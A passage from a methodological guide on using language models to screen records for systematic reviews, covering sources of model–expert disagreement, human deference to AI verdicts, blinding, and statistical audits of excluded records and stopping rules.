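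A model's stated reasons can still help people find the passage in dispute. *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review* tested a GPT model on studies about removal of the oesophagus. Screeners found the model's justifications useful for resolving disagreements, even though its recall was only 67% under the review's stricter criteria.

Mäntylä and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in six software engineering reviews with 1,044 records in total. All six used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, and one added Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers sorted 108 disagreements into seven causes:

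| Cause | Relevant records lost | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| The model inferred a topic that the abstract did not support | 14 | 22 |
| The review's topic was present but was not the paper's main focus | 5 | 18 |
| The model read a term more broadly or narrowly than the reviewers did | 12 | 7 |
| The abstract lacked the necessary information | 10 | 3 |
| The model gave a keyword too much weight | 0 | 8 |
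| The model combined the criteria wrongly | 4 | 0 |
| People made the mistake | 4 | 1 |

Human reviewers missed the four relevant records in the last row, which the models found. One was a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, which both reviewers overlooked and both models kept. The models missed 45 relevant records, almost half of them because of unclear terms or uninformative abstracts. In a typical wrong inclusion, a model kept a paper on managing type 1 diabetes for a review of women in open-source projects because the paper mentioned open-source software.

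These counts come from small models that received no examples, and in two of the reviews a single researcher made the human decisions. The counts are therefore more useful as a checklist of causes than as an estimate of how common each cause is.

### Revising the prompt, the criteria or the label

The prompt needs revising when the experts agree and the written criterion is clear, but the model applies it wrongly. In one of the six reviews, an exclusion criterion read "The task studied is not a software development task." Gemini's reasoning was often correct but its decision wrong, probably because of the negative wording. GPT-4.1 mini did not have this problem. In the same review, meeting either of two inclusion criteria was enough, but the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues fixed this by asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers with an ordinary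 program.

The criteria need revising when a careful newcomer could have made the same mistake as the model. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry, but the researcher counted any company that develops software. Defining "software industry" in the protocol would help both people and models, especially if the definition lists similar cases that the review excludes. The experts then have to recheck every label the new definition could affect, including those on which they and the model agreed.

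An expert's label needs changing when the abstract plainly contradicts it under the criteria as written. A persuasive explanation from the model is not enough. Someone should also re-read a sample of the records on which the experts and the model agreed, because correcting labels only where they disagreed favours the model.

Making the prompt more lenient is the quickest way to raise recall, but it can leave reviewers with many more irrelevant records to read. After poor first results on the psychosis review, Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the criteria and biased the prompt towards inclusion. Grok 4 Fast's recall rose from 15% to 62%, but the number of irrelevant records it kept rose from 91 to 1,548. Gemini Flash's recall rose from 7% to 29%, which is still far too low for any screening role.

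Mäntylä and colleagues also recommend running several models and concentrating human checks on the records where the models disagree. They had not tested whether their recommendations improve screening. Reading these records helps a team clarify the screening criteria, but the team cannot estimate recall from them alone, because they are harder than average and leave out errors that all the models make.

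### Fine-tuning a model on the review's own decisions

When prompting fails, a team can *fine-tune* a model by training it further on the reviewers' decisions. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, did this with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware. Their review covered generative AI in undergraduate computer science teaching. They trained the model on 315 labelled records, 121 of them relevant, and first tested it on another 56.

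On the remaining 8,277 records, the fine-tuned model found 31 of the 34 relevant ones (91%, with an interval from 77% to 97%) and correctly excluded 86% of the irrelevant ones. Before fine-tuning, the model found all 34 but also kept 94% of the irrelevant records. The fine-tuned model also gave identical decisions at three temperature settings.

Precision was 89% on the 56 test records and 2.7% on the other 8,277. It fell mostly because relevant records were much rarer outside the test (0.4%, compared with 30%), but specificity also dropped, from 95% to 86%. A team that had planned its reading from the test would have been unprepared for the more than 1,100 irrelevant records that the model included.

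Training and testing used 138 of the review's 172 relevant records. To find that many in a new review with the same prevalence, experts would have to label about 80% of the records in random order, leaving only about 20% for the model to screen. Fine-tuning therefore looks more promising for updating an existing review, where labels already exist, unless it also works with far fewer relevant examples.

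### When to give up delegation

A low recall score is less likely to be bad luck when the test includes many relevant records. *AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA*, a working report from 2026, describes a test on 11,445 records from an assessment of shingles vaccines. GPT-4o mini found 75 of the 123 records that the human team had sent to full-text reading, a recall of 61%. The confidence interval runs from 52% to 69%, so even its upper end is below VIVE's threshold of 75%.

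Some of the causes looked fixable. The prompt instructed the model to include a study only if it satisfied every criterion, with no allowance for abstracts that omit a detail. In addition, 14% of the records had no abstract, and according to the report, the software tends to exclude such records. The evaluators decided against replacing human screening, recommended using the model only to prioritise records, and began reading the 48 false exclusions to improve the prompt. Any improved version would need testing on records other than those 48.

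A team should stop trying to delegate exclusions to the model if a revised prompt fails again on fresh records, because each further attempt uses up labelled records and makes it more likely that a prompt will pass by chance. It should stop sooner if the experts cannot agree on the labels, since the test then has no reliable standard. Some reviews are also too small to test. If a search returns 1,000 records and 2% are relevant, there are only 20 relevant records. Even if experts labelled all 1,000 and the model missed none of the 20, the team could be 95% confident only that recall exceeded 86%, and no records would be left for the model to screen.

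## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the model's

When a person and a model both screen every record, the person can recover a false exclusion only by disagreeing with the model. In the invented review, an assistant with a recall of 0.78 would keep 12 or 13 of the model's 16 false exclusions if the two made independent errors. But if the word "exclude" appears beside each record, the assistant may give way on some that they would otherwise have kept. If *g* is the share on which they give way,

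joint recall = 1 − (1 − model's recall) × [1 − person's recall × (1 − *g*)]

| Share on which the assistant gives way | Relevant records missed by both | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 4 | 98% |
| A quarter | 7 | 97% |
| Half | 10 | 95% |
| All | 16 | 92% |

If an assistant defers to the model half the time, the two together miss about 10, the same as two assistants working without a model. The team would probably not notice, because the assistant and the model would seem to agree unusually well.

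A visible "keep" does less harm. Under the either-keeps rule, the record goes to full-text reading whatever the person decides.

### What happens when people see the AI's answer

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 preprint, tested this directly in abstract screening. In its preregistered experiments, 977 people (Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals) judged abstracts and decided which to include. The experiments randomly assigned participants to see an AI recommend the abstracts, see it disapprove of them, or see no AI input. Each participant also judged abstracts with a prestigious journal's name, with a less prestigious one and with none.

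The AI's appraisals biased decisions in all three groups. The preprint's abstract describes the effect as strong and consistent but does not give its size, so the experiments suggest that *g* is above zero but do not show which row of the table is realistic. Journal names mattered much less. They mainly led people to include more irrelevant abstracts under a prestigious journal's name, an error that full-text reading can correct.

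Other tasks give some idea of how large the effect can be. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue samples, some with advice from an AI that was wrong on ten of the samples. People with the AI rejected most of the wrong advice but still misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, about three times the 0.7 misclassified by people working alone.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them and felt more confident in their answers. When the researchers judged the model against these assisted labels, its measured performance rose significantly. Experts who see the model's output while labelling records for a local test could therefore make the model look better than it is.

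The best evidence from professionals comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1,119,191 women in England. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for about a third of the women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second did so 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision.

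That last result is reassuring for reviewers, since a visible decision not to recall resembles a visible exclusion. It is not conclusive, because very few of the women whom the first reader passed had cancer, and second readers could have deferred to the first on those few without changing the overall rate much. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which pairs of readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% when not. In Cooper and colleagues' own data, cancer detection was about the same with and without blinding, but most centres used mainly one or the other, so differences between centres may have affected the comparison.

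These studies suggest that people defer to the model on some of its exclusions, but probably not on most. Trained readers seem less easily swayed than online workers. Hiding the model's decisions doesn't increase the number of records reviewers must read in the first pass, so it is worth doing even if it improves recall only slightly.

### Checking values that an AI had extracted

Some teams will still ask a person to check the model's decisions rather than screen independently. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what affects the quality of such checks. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants accepted each value or marked it as incorrect.

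Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things:

- Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that also accounted for participants' characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three values made a meaningful difference.

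A screening program that demands a written justification whenever a reviewer overrules the model's exclusion could lower recall while appearing to improve accuracy. That would be a bad trade, because accepting a wrong exclusion can lose an eligible study. Keeping a record in the review should take no more effort than excluding it.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views of AI and automation accepted more of the wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. A review team would still be wise not to rely only on the member who is most enthusiastic about AI to check the model.

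Participants caught 82% of the values with a spelling mistake or invented figure, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions participants had been given. Many false exclusions in screening are closer to the second kind, as when a model interprets "mental health" too narrowly. Every participant saw the supposed AI values, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without them. They also checked only ten tables each, and most of the last seven contained errors. A reviewer checking the invented model's exclusions would find only about one relevant record in every 520, and so would have far less reason to stay alert.

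### Judging first does not protect a judgement that can still change

A natural compromise is to have reviewers decide on each record before seeing the model's answer, then let them reconsider. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements that clearly pointed to guilt or innocence and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence.

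Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the verdict first. The first group then saw the verdict and could keep or change their judgement. At this stage, 43.2% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases found the same pattern.

In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong verdict and, judging by the published counts, another 67 chose "medium". The wrong advice mostly made people less sure. In screening, that would do little harm if reviewers could answer "unclear" and the program kept the record. If they could only choose "include" or "exclude", some might change a correct inclusion to an exclusion.

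Agudo and colleagues recommend that the person judge first, that the AI then give a second opinion, and that someone else make the final decision if the two disagree. Screening software should therefore lock the reviewer's first decision and store any later opinion separately.

### Finishing before anyone opens the output

Even if the program locks each decision, a reviewer who sees the model's answer straight afterwards learns how the model applies the criteria and may begin to apply them the same way to later records. Earlier work had found that people repeated an AI's errors after its advice stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* examined this effect by having participants classify tissue samples first with biased AI advice and then without it. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the effect.

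It is safer to finish all human screening before any screener opens the model's output. This need not delay the review, since the model runs in hours while human screening takes weeks. Someone who is not screening can run the model, check that every record has an answer, and keep the output from the screeners. An expert who read the model's disagreements during the local test has already seen its reasoning, so a colleague who has not would make a better independent screener.

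Anything that would let the reviewer guess the model's verdict must be hidden along with the verdict itself. In AISysRev, the view meant for reviews where people screen every paper also shows recommendations from several models. Huotala and colleagues intend these only as suggestions, but a suggestion is enough to influence the reviewer. A team using such a tool as a second screener should turn off the recommendations or have people screen in other software.

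The order of the records can also reveal how the model rated them. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* lists rank-order bias among the concerns about AI tools, meaning that a record's place in the ranking can influence whether people include it. Showing the records in random order avoids this. If the queue contains only records that the model kept, reviewers know its decision on all of them, and the team can hide it only by mixing in some records that the model excluded.

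Some teams already blind their human checks. *LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Public Health* had people judge a subset of titles without seeing the model's answers. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system for screening and data extraction, had two annotators label 177 records without seeing the system's output. On the biomedical records, the system agreed with each annotator more closely than they agreed with each other. This agreement would be much weaker evidence if the annotators had seen the system's decisions first.

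### Planting known relevant records

Blinding cannot help if the reviewer has stopped paying attention. The team can measure attention by mixing records known to be relevant into the queue and counting how many the reviewer keeps. Beck and colleagues suggest a similar measure for future experiments, with deliberately chosen items placed throughout the task.

The hypothetical team can plant the 50 relevant records from its local test, provided that the reviewer did not help to label them. Adding them to the 10,000 records would raise the proportion of relevant records only from 2% to about 2.5%. The planted records should have the same format as the others and be spread randomly through the queue. The team should tell reviewers that the queue contains planted records, but not how many or where, and remove the extra copies before it counts results.

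Fifty planted records are enough to identify a reviewer who misses half of the relevant records, but not to judge the reviewer's work on a single afternoon, because a planted record appears only about once every 200 records, or every three hours. Even a fall from finding 21 of 25 planted records in the first half of screening to 15 of 25 in the second could be due to chance. A team that sees such a fall should still have someone else rescreen part of the second half.

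Good results on planted records do not prove that a reviewer is independent of the model, because an attentive person can recognise an obvious case and still follow the model on a doubtful one. Schroeder and colleagues mixed check questions with clear answers into their labelling task. Participants failed 11.6% of these, and those who saw AI suggestions did not fail significantly more often, even though the suggestions changed their other labels. The four planted records that the model wrongly excluded in the local test are therefore the most informative, since they show whether the reviewer keeps records that the model misses. Four are too few to calculate a rate, but if the reviewer excludes all of them, the reviewer and the model may be misreading the criteria in the same way.

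### Limiting session length

The argument for short sessions rests mostly on common sense. *Fast-Track Your Abstract Screening* says abstract screening often leads to fatigue and cognitive bias, but there seems to be no direct test of how long a reviewer can screen before recall falls. Beck and colleagues suspect their ten-table task was too short to show fatigue.

At 0.9 minutes per record, one person would need 150 hours to read the 10,000 records, or 75 two-hour sessions of about 130 records each. Two hours is only a convenient starting point. The limit has little downside unless people must work longer to meet a deadline, and the program can record the time of each decision so that the team can compare decisions on planted records read early and late in a session.

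### When the model's reasons help

There is a good case for showing reviewers why the model made each decision. They can check a quoted phrase against the abstract in seconds, and the quotation may point them to something they overlooked. Wang, Qasem and colleagues found that answers on individual criteria made screening easier to audit in their emergency-care review, where people settled the disagreements.

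Written reasons may also encourage people to question the model. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment on screening innovations in which screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject an entry overruled more of them, especially when the AI gave written reasons. However, the study measured engagement by tracking mouse movements, and screeners who move the mouse more over an explanation may already doubt it.

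Showing reviewers the model's reasons does not always save time. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers averaged 54 seconds per item without suggested labels and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Those labels came without reasons, which would have added more to read.

The team can get most of the benefit by showing the reasons only after both screeners have finished, and only for some disagreements. In the invented review, the roughly 1,660 disagreements between the assistant and the model would be of two kinds:

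| Disagreement | Records | Relevant records among them |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps, the model excludes | about 180 | 12 or 13 |
| The assistant excludes, the model keeps | about 1,480 | about 40 |

The 180 records can go straight to full-text reading without anyone seeing the model's reasons for excluding them. Reading them would take about 21 hours, at seven minutes each. Discussing the abstracts further could save some of that time, but reviewers might then be persuaded by a wrong explanation and exclude studies that the assistant had put back.

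The model's reasons are more useful and less dangerous for the other 1,480 records, which the model would keep but a person excluded. A reader who trusts these reasons too much will mainly send extra papers to full-text reading. A colleague who did not make the original decision should settle these disagreements while looking at the abstract, the assistant's decision and the model's answers on each criterion. For example, if the assistant excluded the school garden study because it had no comparison group, the colleague could see from the model's "unclear" that the abstract does not rule one out.

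## Auditing the records the model excluded

When the model screens first, nobody reads its 8,346 exclusions unless the team samples them. The share of correct exclusions in such a sample, which is the obvious figure to report, is usually high even when the model has excluded many relevant records.

### Why 99% correct exclusions can go with poor recall

*Automating Screening of Titles and Abstracts in Systematic Reviews* compared GPT-4o mini with expert reviewers on 15,605 records from five medical reviews. The experts agreed with 99.1% of the model's exclusions, yet its recall was only 83.2%. The published counts are enough to work out how many relevant records it lost:

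- The model kept 549 relevant and 2,218 irrelevant records, so it excluded 15,605 − 549 − 2,218 = 12,838.
- The 549 were 83.2% of all the relevant records, so there were 549 / 0.832, or about 660.
- The model therefore lost 660 − 549 = 111 relevant records.
- Those 111 are 0.9% of the 12,838 exclusions, and the other 99.1% were correct.

The 0.9% looks harmless because irrelevant records make up nearly all of the 12,838.

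The share of exclusions that are relevant has several names. Medical papers often call it the false omission rate. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call it *elusion* and note that it is mostly lawyers who use it, when they search large collections of documents for a court case. Elusion alone says little about recall, because 2% of a large pile is more lost records than 2% of a small one. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make this point about ranked screening, and it applies equally to a language model's exclusions. The team has to turn the share into a number of records and compare it with the number of relevant records it has found:

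recall = relevant records kept / (relevant records kept + elusion × records excluded)

In the invented review, elusion is 16 / 8,346, or 0.19%, and recall is 184 / (184 + 16), or 92%.

### What a 10% sample can show

The documentation for AIscreenR tentatively recommends checking a random sample of about 10% of the model's exclusions. In the invented review, that sample would be 835 records and would contain, on average, 1.6 of the 16 relevant records the model missed.

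Each relevant record the model wrongly excluded has a 90% chance of falling outside the audit sample. The chance that all 16 fall outside it is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so nearly one audit in five would find no wrongly excluded records even though the model had missed 8% of the relevant ones.

A team that finds nothing can still say something about the worst case. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Here 3/835 is 0.36%, and 0.36% of 8,346 is 30 records. With 184 relevant records kept and 30 missed, recall would be 184 / 214, or 86%. (The shortcut is slightly pessimistic. An exact calculation allows 28 missed records and a recall of 87%.)

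Finding a few misses gives only a very rough estimate of the total. If the sample contains two relevant records, the team would estimate that there are about 20 among all the excluded records. The 95% interval runs from 3 to about 70, which puts the model's recall between 73% and 98%.

### How many exclusions to read for 95% recall

A team that wants to support a particular recall can work backwards to the sample it needs. Suppose the target is 95%.

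1. Find the smallest number of missed records that would break the target. With 184 kept, 9 misses give a recall of 184 / 193, or 95.3%, and 10 give 94.8%. The audit therefore has to rule out 10 or more, a number called *m* below.
2. If the team reads a random share *f* of the exclusions, the chance that all *m* missed records fall outside the sample is about (1 − *f*)^*m*.
3. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)^*m* = 0.05 gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).
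4. With *m* = 10, *f* is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. The team has to read about 2,160 of the 8,346 exclusions and find no relevant record among them.

The team cannot do the first step until people have checked the kept records and found that 184 of them are relevant.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that the invented model, with its true recall of 92%, would pass each audit.

| Recall to support | Missed records to rule out | Share of exclusions to read | Records | Chance of passing |
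|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 33 or more | 9% | 720 | 23% |
| 90% | 21 or more | 13% | 1,110 | 10% |
| 95% | 10 or more | 26% | 2,160 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 4 or more | 53% | 4,400 | Almost none |

The model nearly always fails the 95% audit, as it should, since its recall is below 95%. Its recall is above 90%, but it would also fail the 85% and 90% audits in the first two rows most of the time, because a single relevant record in the sample is enough to fail it. Even a model with 98% recall, which misses 4 of the 200 relevant records, would pass the 95% audit only about one time in three.

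Allowing one miss makes the audit less likely to fail a good model but requires a larger sample. To support 95% recall, the team would then have to read about 36% of the excluded records, or 3,040. The team has to choose between the two designs before reading any records, because starting with the smaller sample and extending it only after finding a miss gives a bad model two chances to pass.

Reading 2,160 exclusions takes one person more than 30 hours, and some teams will reasonably decide that this is too much work. They can check a smaller sample instead. If a 10% sample finds no wrongly excluded records, the team can still report that recall is probably at least 86%, which readers of the review can weigh.

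### Readers who know the answer, and readers who miss things

The formulas are valid only if whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant record in it, and people miss some. If one assistant with a recall of 0.78 reads the sample, a relevant record the model excluded is found only if it falls in the sample and the assistant recognises it. To rule out 10 misses, the assistant would have to read 33% of the exclusions (26% / 0.78), or about 2,770 records. Using two independent readers mostly removes this problem but doubles the reading.

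Readers also should not know what the model decided about each record. If a file contains only exclusions, they can infer the decision, so the team should mix in records that the model kept.

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) audited a sample of the records a model had excluded from a review of how language models judge whether software works correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 records, kept 178 and excluded 2,067. The researchers combined the 178 kept records with a random 10% of the exclusions (207 records), spread across the model's stated reasons for exclusion. Two people screened the combined set of 385 without seeing the model's decisions or each other's.

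Mughal and Bilal found one relevant record among the 207 exclusions they checked. They estimate that the other 1,860 exclusions contain about nine more, with an interval from roughly 0 to 50, and they list these possible misses as a threat to the review's validity.

Their headline recall of 99.1% is less sound. It comes from the combined set, in which the model kept 114 of the 115 relevant records. But that set contained every record the model kept and only a tenth of those it excluded, so the one miss represents about ten. Weighted properly, recall is 114 / 124, or 92%. If misses were as common as the upper end of their interval, recall would be 69%. Nyyssölä and colleagues' figure for log-anomaly papers has a similar weighting problem.

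The two readers' rule for disagreements may also have hidden some misses. If one answered "maybe" and the other "exclude", the record counted as irrelevant. This rule saves full-text reading when applied to records the model kept, but it makes the model look better when applied to the audited exclusions. It would be safer to check the full text of any exclusion that either reader doubts.

### An audit of 41,742 exclusions on opioid policy

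The difference between a low error rate and high recall matters most when a search is very large. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) screened the literature on American federal and state policies against the opioid crisis. Their search found 45,855 studies, of which 43,480 had abstracts, and GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of those, or 96%.

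The team audited the exclusions twice. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 screened 950 articles and rated its confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. From the 830 it excluded, the team drew 50 at each level of confidence. Two people judged the 150 articles separately, settled their differences and found one wrong exclusion, which GPT-4 had made with medium confidence. After slightly adjusting the criteria and running GPT-4 on the whole database, the team drew another 100 exclusions at random and found no errors.

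The team had decided beforehand to accept up to 10% of the exclusions being wrong. GPT-4 easily met that standard, with no errors in 100 exclusions and a 95% interval whose upper limit was about 4%.

However, only 608 articles remained after people checked those that GPT-4 had kept. Four per cent of 41,742 is about 1,670, so the audit is compatible with GPT-4 having missed almost three times as many relevant articles as it found, which would be a recall of 27%. At the full 10% tolerance, recall would be 13%. A program that excluded every article unread would probably also have stayed within that tolerance, because so few of the articles were relevant.

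GPT-4 may have missed very little, but the audit was too small to tell. According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 1% of the exclusions, 417 articles, were wrong, but 417 seems to be 1% of 41,742 rather than a count of errors. To support even that claim with 95% confidence, the team would have needed to check a sample of about 300 exclusions and find no misses, and losing 417 articles would still mean a recall of only 59%. To support 95% recall, the team would have needed a sample of about 3,620 with no misses.

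Rubinstein and colleagues say that their error rate may be less acceptable for a systematic review that pools every eligible study. For an overview of a policy field, it is defensible for the team to set its own error tolerance, but the tolerance would be easier to judge as a share of the relevant articles than of the exclusions.

### When the audit finds a miss

In a 10% sample of the excluded records, each missed record represents about ten in the full set. Restoring only the one that was found leaves about nine others wrongly excluded.

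The team should first find out why the model excluded the record and whether it excluded others for the same reason. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* found only three studies that described what falsely excluded records have in common. They mentioned two features, publication in a language other than English and abstracts that lacked the necessary details. In one scoping review, 11 of the 134 included publications (8%) had been falsely excluded and had uninformative titles and abstracts.

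If the program has stored an answer for each criterion, the team can look for other exclusions with the same cause. Suppose the team auditing the school gardening review finds a trial that the model excluded because the abstract describes "two groups of schools" without calling either a control group. The program can then list every record whose only "no" was on the comparison question. A person can read 300 such records in an afternoon or two, but if there are 3,000, the team should reword the question and run the model again.

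Sometimes the misses have nothing in common. If they are borderline records that scored just below the threshold, lowering the threshold is the better remedy. If several unrelated misses scored far below it, neither remedy is likely to help much, and the team may have to use the model only alongside a person who reads every record.

After any change, the model has to rescreen the records it excluded. It doesn't need to rescreen the records it kept, since that could only lose some of them. The team then draws a new random sample from the records the model still excludes, leaving out any that people have already read. The team cannot use the old sample, or any other records used for tuning, to show that the change worked.

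Repeating an audit makes it more likely that a faulty model will pass by chance. If a team keeps drawing fresh 10% samples without changing anything, a model that has wrongly excluded 16 relevant records has an 18% chance of passing the first time and about a 46% chance of passing at least once in three. Lewis and colleagues analyse the same bias in legal searches, where a common rule is to check estimated recall after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Because the estimate varies by chance, it tends to be too high when it first reaches the target. In their simple example, with a target of 50% and an estimate based on ten sampled relevant documents, true recall at the stopping point averages only 45%.

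Repeating an audit is more defensible if the model has changed since the last one, but each attempt still gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Reviewers can correct for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the permitted 5% between them. With two attempts, each must meet a limit of 2.5%, so the share of records to read rises from 26% to 1 − 0.025^0.1, or 31%, which is about 2,570 records per audit.

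### Random samples and targeted checks

Reading a random sample of exclusions is an inefficient way to find missed records, since only one exclusion in 520 is relevant. Reviewers can find more per hour with targeted checks, which cover the exclusions more likely to be mistakes, but they cannot use most of these checks to estimate how many missed records remain.

| Check | What it is good at finding | What it can estimate |
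|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all exclusions | Any kind of miss, slowly | The number missed, and so recall, with an interval |
| Exclusions just below the threshold | Borderline records | Misses in that band only |
| A list of studies the team already knows | Gross failures, within minutes | Recall on well-known studies, probably too high |
| Reference lists of included studies | Misses by the search as well as the model | Recall on studies that others cite |

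If the model gives scores, it makes sense to start with the records just below the threshold. The slider in *TiAb Review Plugin* previews how many records each threshold would keep, so a team can see how many more it would have to read if it lowered the threshold. The team can't tell how many of those extra records are relevant without reading them.

This check misses records that the model misclassified with high confidence. Garrison (2026) used GPT-5 and ASReview to rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. Some studies included in the reviews did not rank highly, and Garrison concluded that people still had to read every abstract.

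The easiest check is to see whether the model excluded any studies the team already knows are relevant. If it excluded three out of a dozen, the screening has a serious problem, and the team doesn't need a random sample to prove it. If it kept them all, that is much weaker evidence that the screening works, because known studies tend to be the easy ones and may have shaped the prompt.

Reference lists can uncover relevant studies that the search never found, so the team has to check whether each new study is in its file of exclusions before counting it as a screening error. A study that is in the file is a definite miss. Mughal and Bilal added 29 studies to their original 54 by following citations in both directions. Some of the 29 may have appeared after the database search or used words that the query did not cover, so the number is not a count of screening errors. Checking reference lists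 is also more likely to find studies that other authors cite, and it may miss a whole line of research that the model excluded.

Targeted and random checks work well together because the targeted check finds missed records and the random check tests the improved result. Suppose that 600 of the invented model's exclusions score just below the threshold, and that 9 of the 16 missed records are among them. Reading all 600 would raise the number of relevant records found to 193 of 200, a recall of 96.5%. To support 95% recall, the team would then have to read a random sample of about 1,850 of the remaining 7,746 exclusions without finding a miss. Its chance of passing would be about 15%, compared with less than 1% if it had not read the 600 first.

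### Stopping rules for ranked screening

The audit resembles the older problem of deciding when to stop reading records that software has ranked. Every record below the stopping point is excluded without anyone checking it.

Many teams stop screening after a fixed run of irrelevant records, such as 50 or 100. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested several such rules on 21 sets of records from completed reviews. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but fell short of 95% recall in 39% of cases. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, a later commentary by Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), adds that recall under this rule could be as low as 53% at the fifth percentile. The right run length varies between reviews, and nobody knows what it is until all the relevant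 records have been found.

Another method is to estimate the number of relevant records from a random sample at the start and stop once that many have been found. It fails because the estimate is rarely close enough. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings with ASReview on five sets of records, and this rule worked reliably in only 2% of the simulations. In one, it missed 84 relevant studies. Stopping after a fixed percentage of the records did no better as a general rule, because finding every relevant study meant reading an average of 3% of one set and 77% of another.

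Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a statistical test instead. People read the ranked records for a while, then switch to reading the remaining ones in random order. After each record, the software asks how likely the results so far would be if recall were still below the target. The calculation starts from the smallest number of relevant records that could have been left at the switch if the team had missed its target:

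*m* = ⌊*S* / *T* − *R* + 1⌋

Here *R* is the number of relevant records found before the switch, *S* is that number plus any found in the random sample, *T* is the target recall, and the brackets mean rounding down. The software then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without putting anything back, to calculate the chance of drawing so few relevant records if *m* of them were in the remaining pile. When the chance falls below 5%, people can stop screening.

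With the invented review's numbers, *R* and *S* are both 184 and *T* is 0.95, so *m* is 193.7 − 184 + 1 = 10.7, rounded down to 10. The exclusion audit above is the same test for a sample with no relevant records.

In the simulations, this test missed the 95% target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading on average. A second version skips the random sample and treats the latest stretch of ranked records as if it were random, which is cautious as long as the ranking does no worse than chance. This version missed the target in about 1% of cases and saved 17% of the reading.

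Both savings are much smaller than developers of ranking software usually report, and they shrink further when relevant records are scarce. In one set, 47 of the 5,999 records were relevant. After the ranking had found 45 of the 47, 5,029 records remained, and the test had to rule out that 3 or more of these were relevant. The audit formula requires a random sample of about 63% of the remaining records, or nearly 3,200, with no relevant records in it.

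Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally correct for testing after every record, though their simulations suggest that the effect is small. Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Experts first label a random sample that contains some relevant documents. The review then continues until the reviewers find a set number of those relevant documents, chosen so that the review meets its target with the stated confidence. Lewis and colleagues also found that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of reading, because with a small one the team must read far beyond its target to be safe.

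Callaghan and colleagues want any stopping rule to let users choose a target recall, give a confidence level for having reached it, and require no settings that depend on unknown facts about the records. Practice falls short of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published syntheses in which software had excluded records automatically. Fifty-seven did not name their stopping criterion, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations.

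These rules can work with a language model if it gives each record a score. People read from the highest score downwards, past the threshold if necessary, and then apply the test to the remaining records. The version with a random sample is valid however bad the scores are, because poor scores only mean more reading. The version without one is riskier because a model that misreads a criterion may give a whole group of relevant studies its lowest scores, which could leave the records at the bottom richer in relevant studies than the ones just above them. Scores that hardly vary, like those of Llama 3.1 8B on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, provide no useful order. If the model gives only "include" or "exclude", the records can't be ranked and the team needs an ordinary audit.

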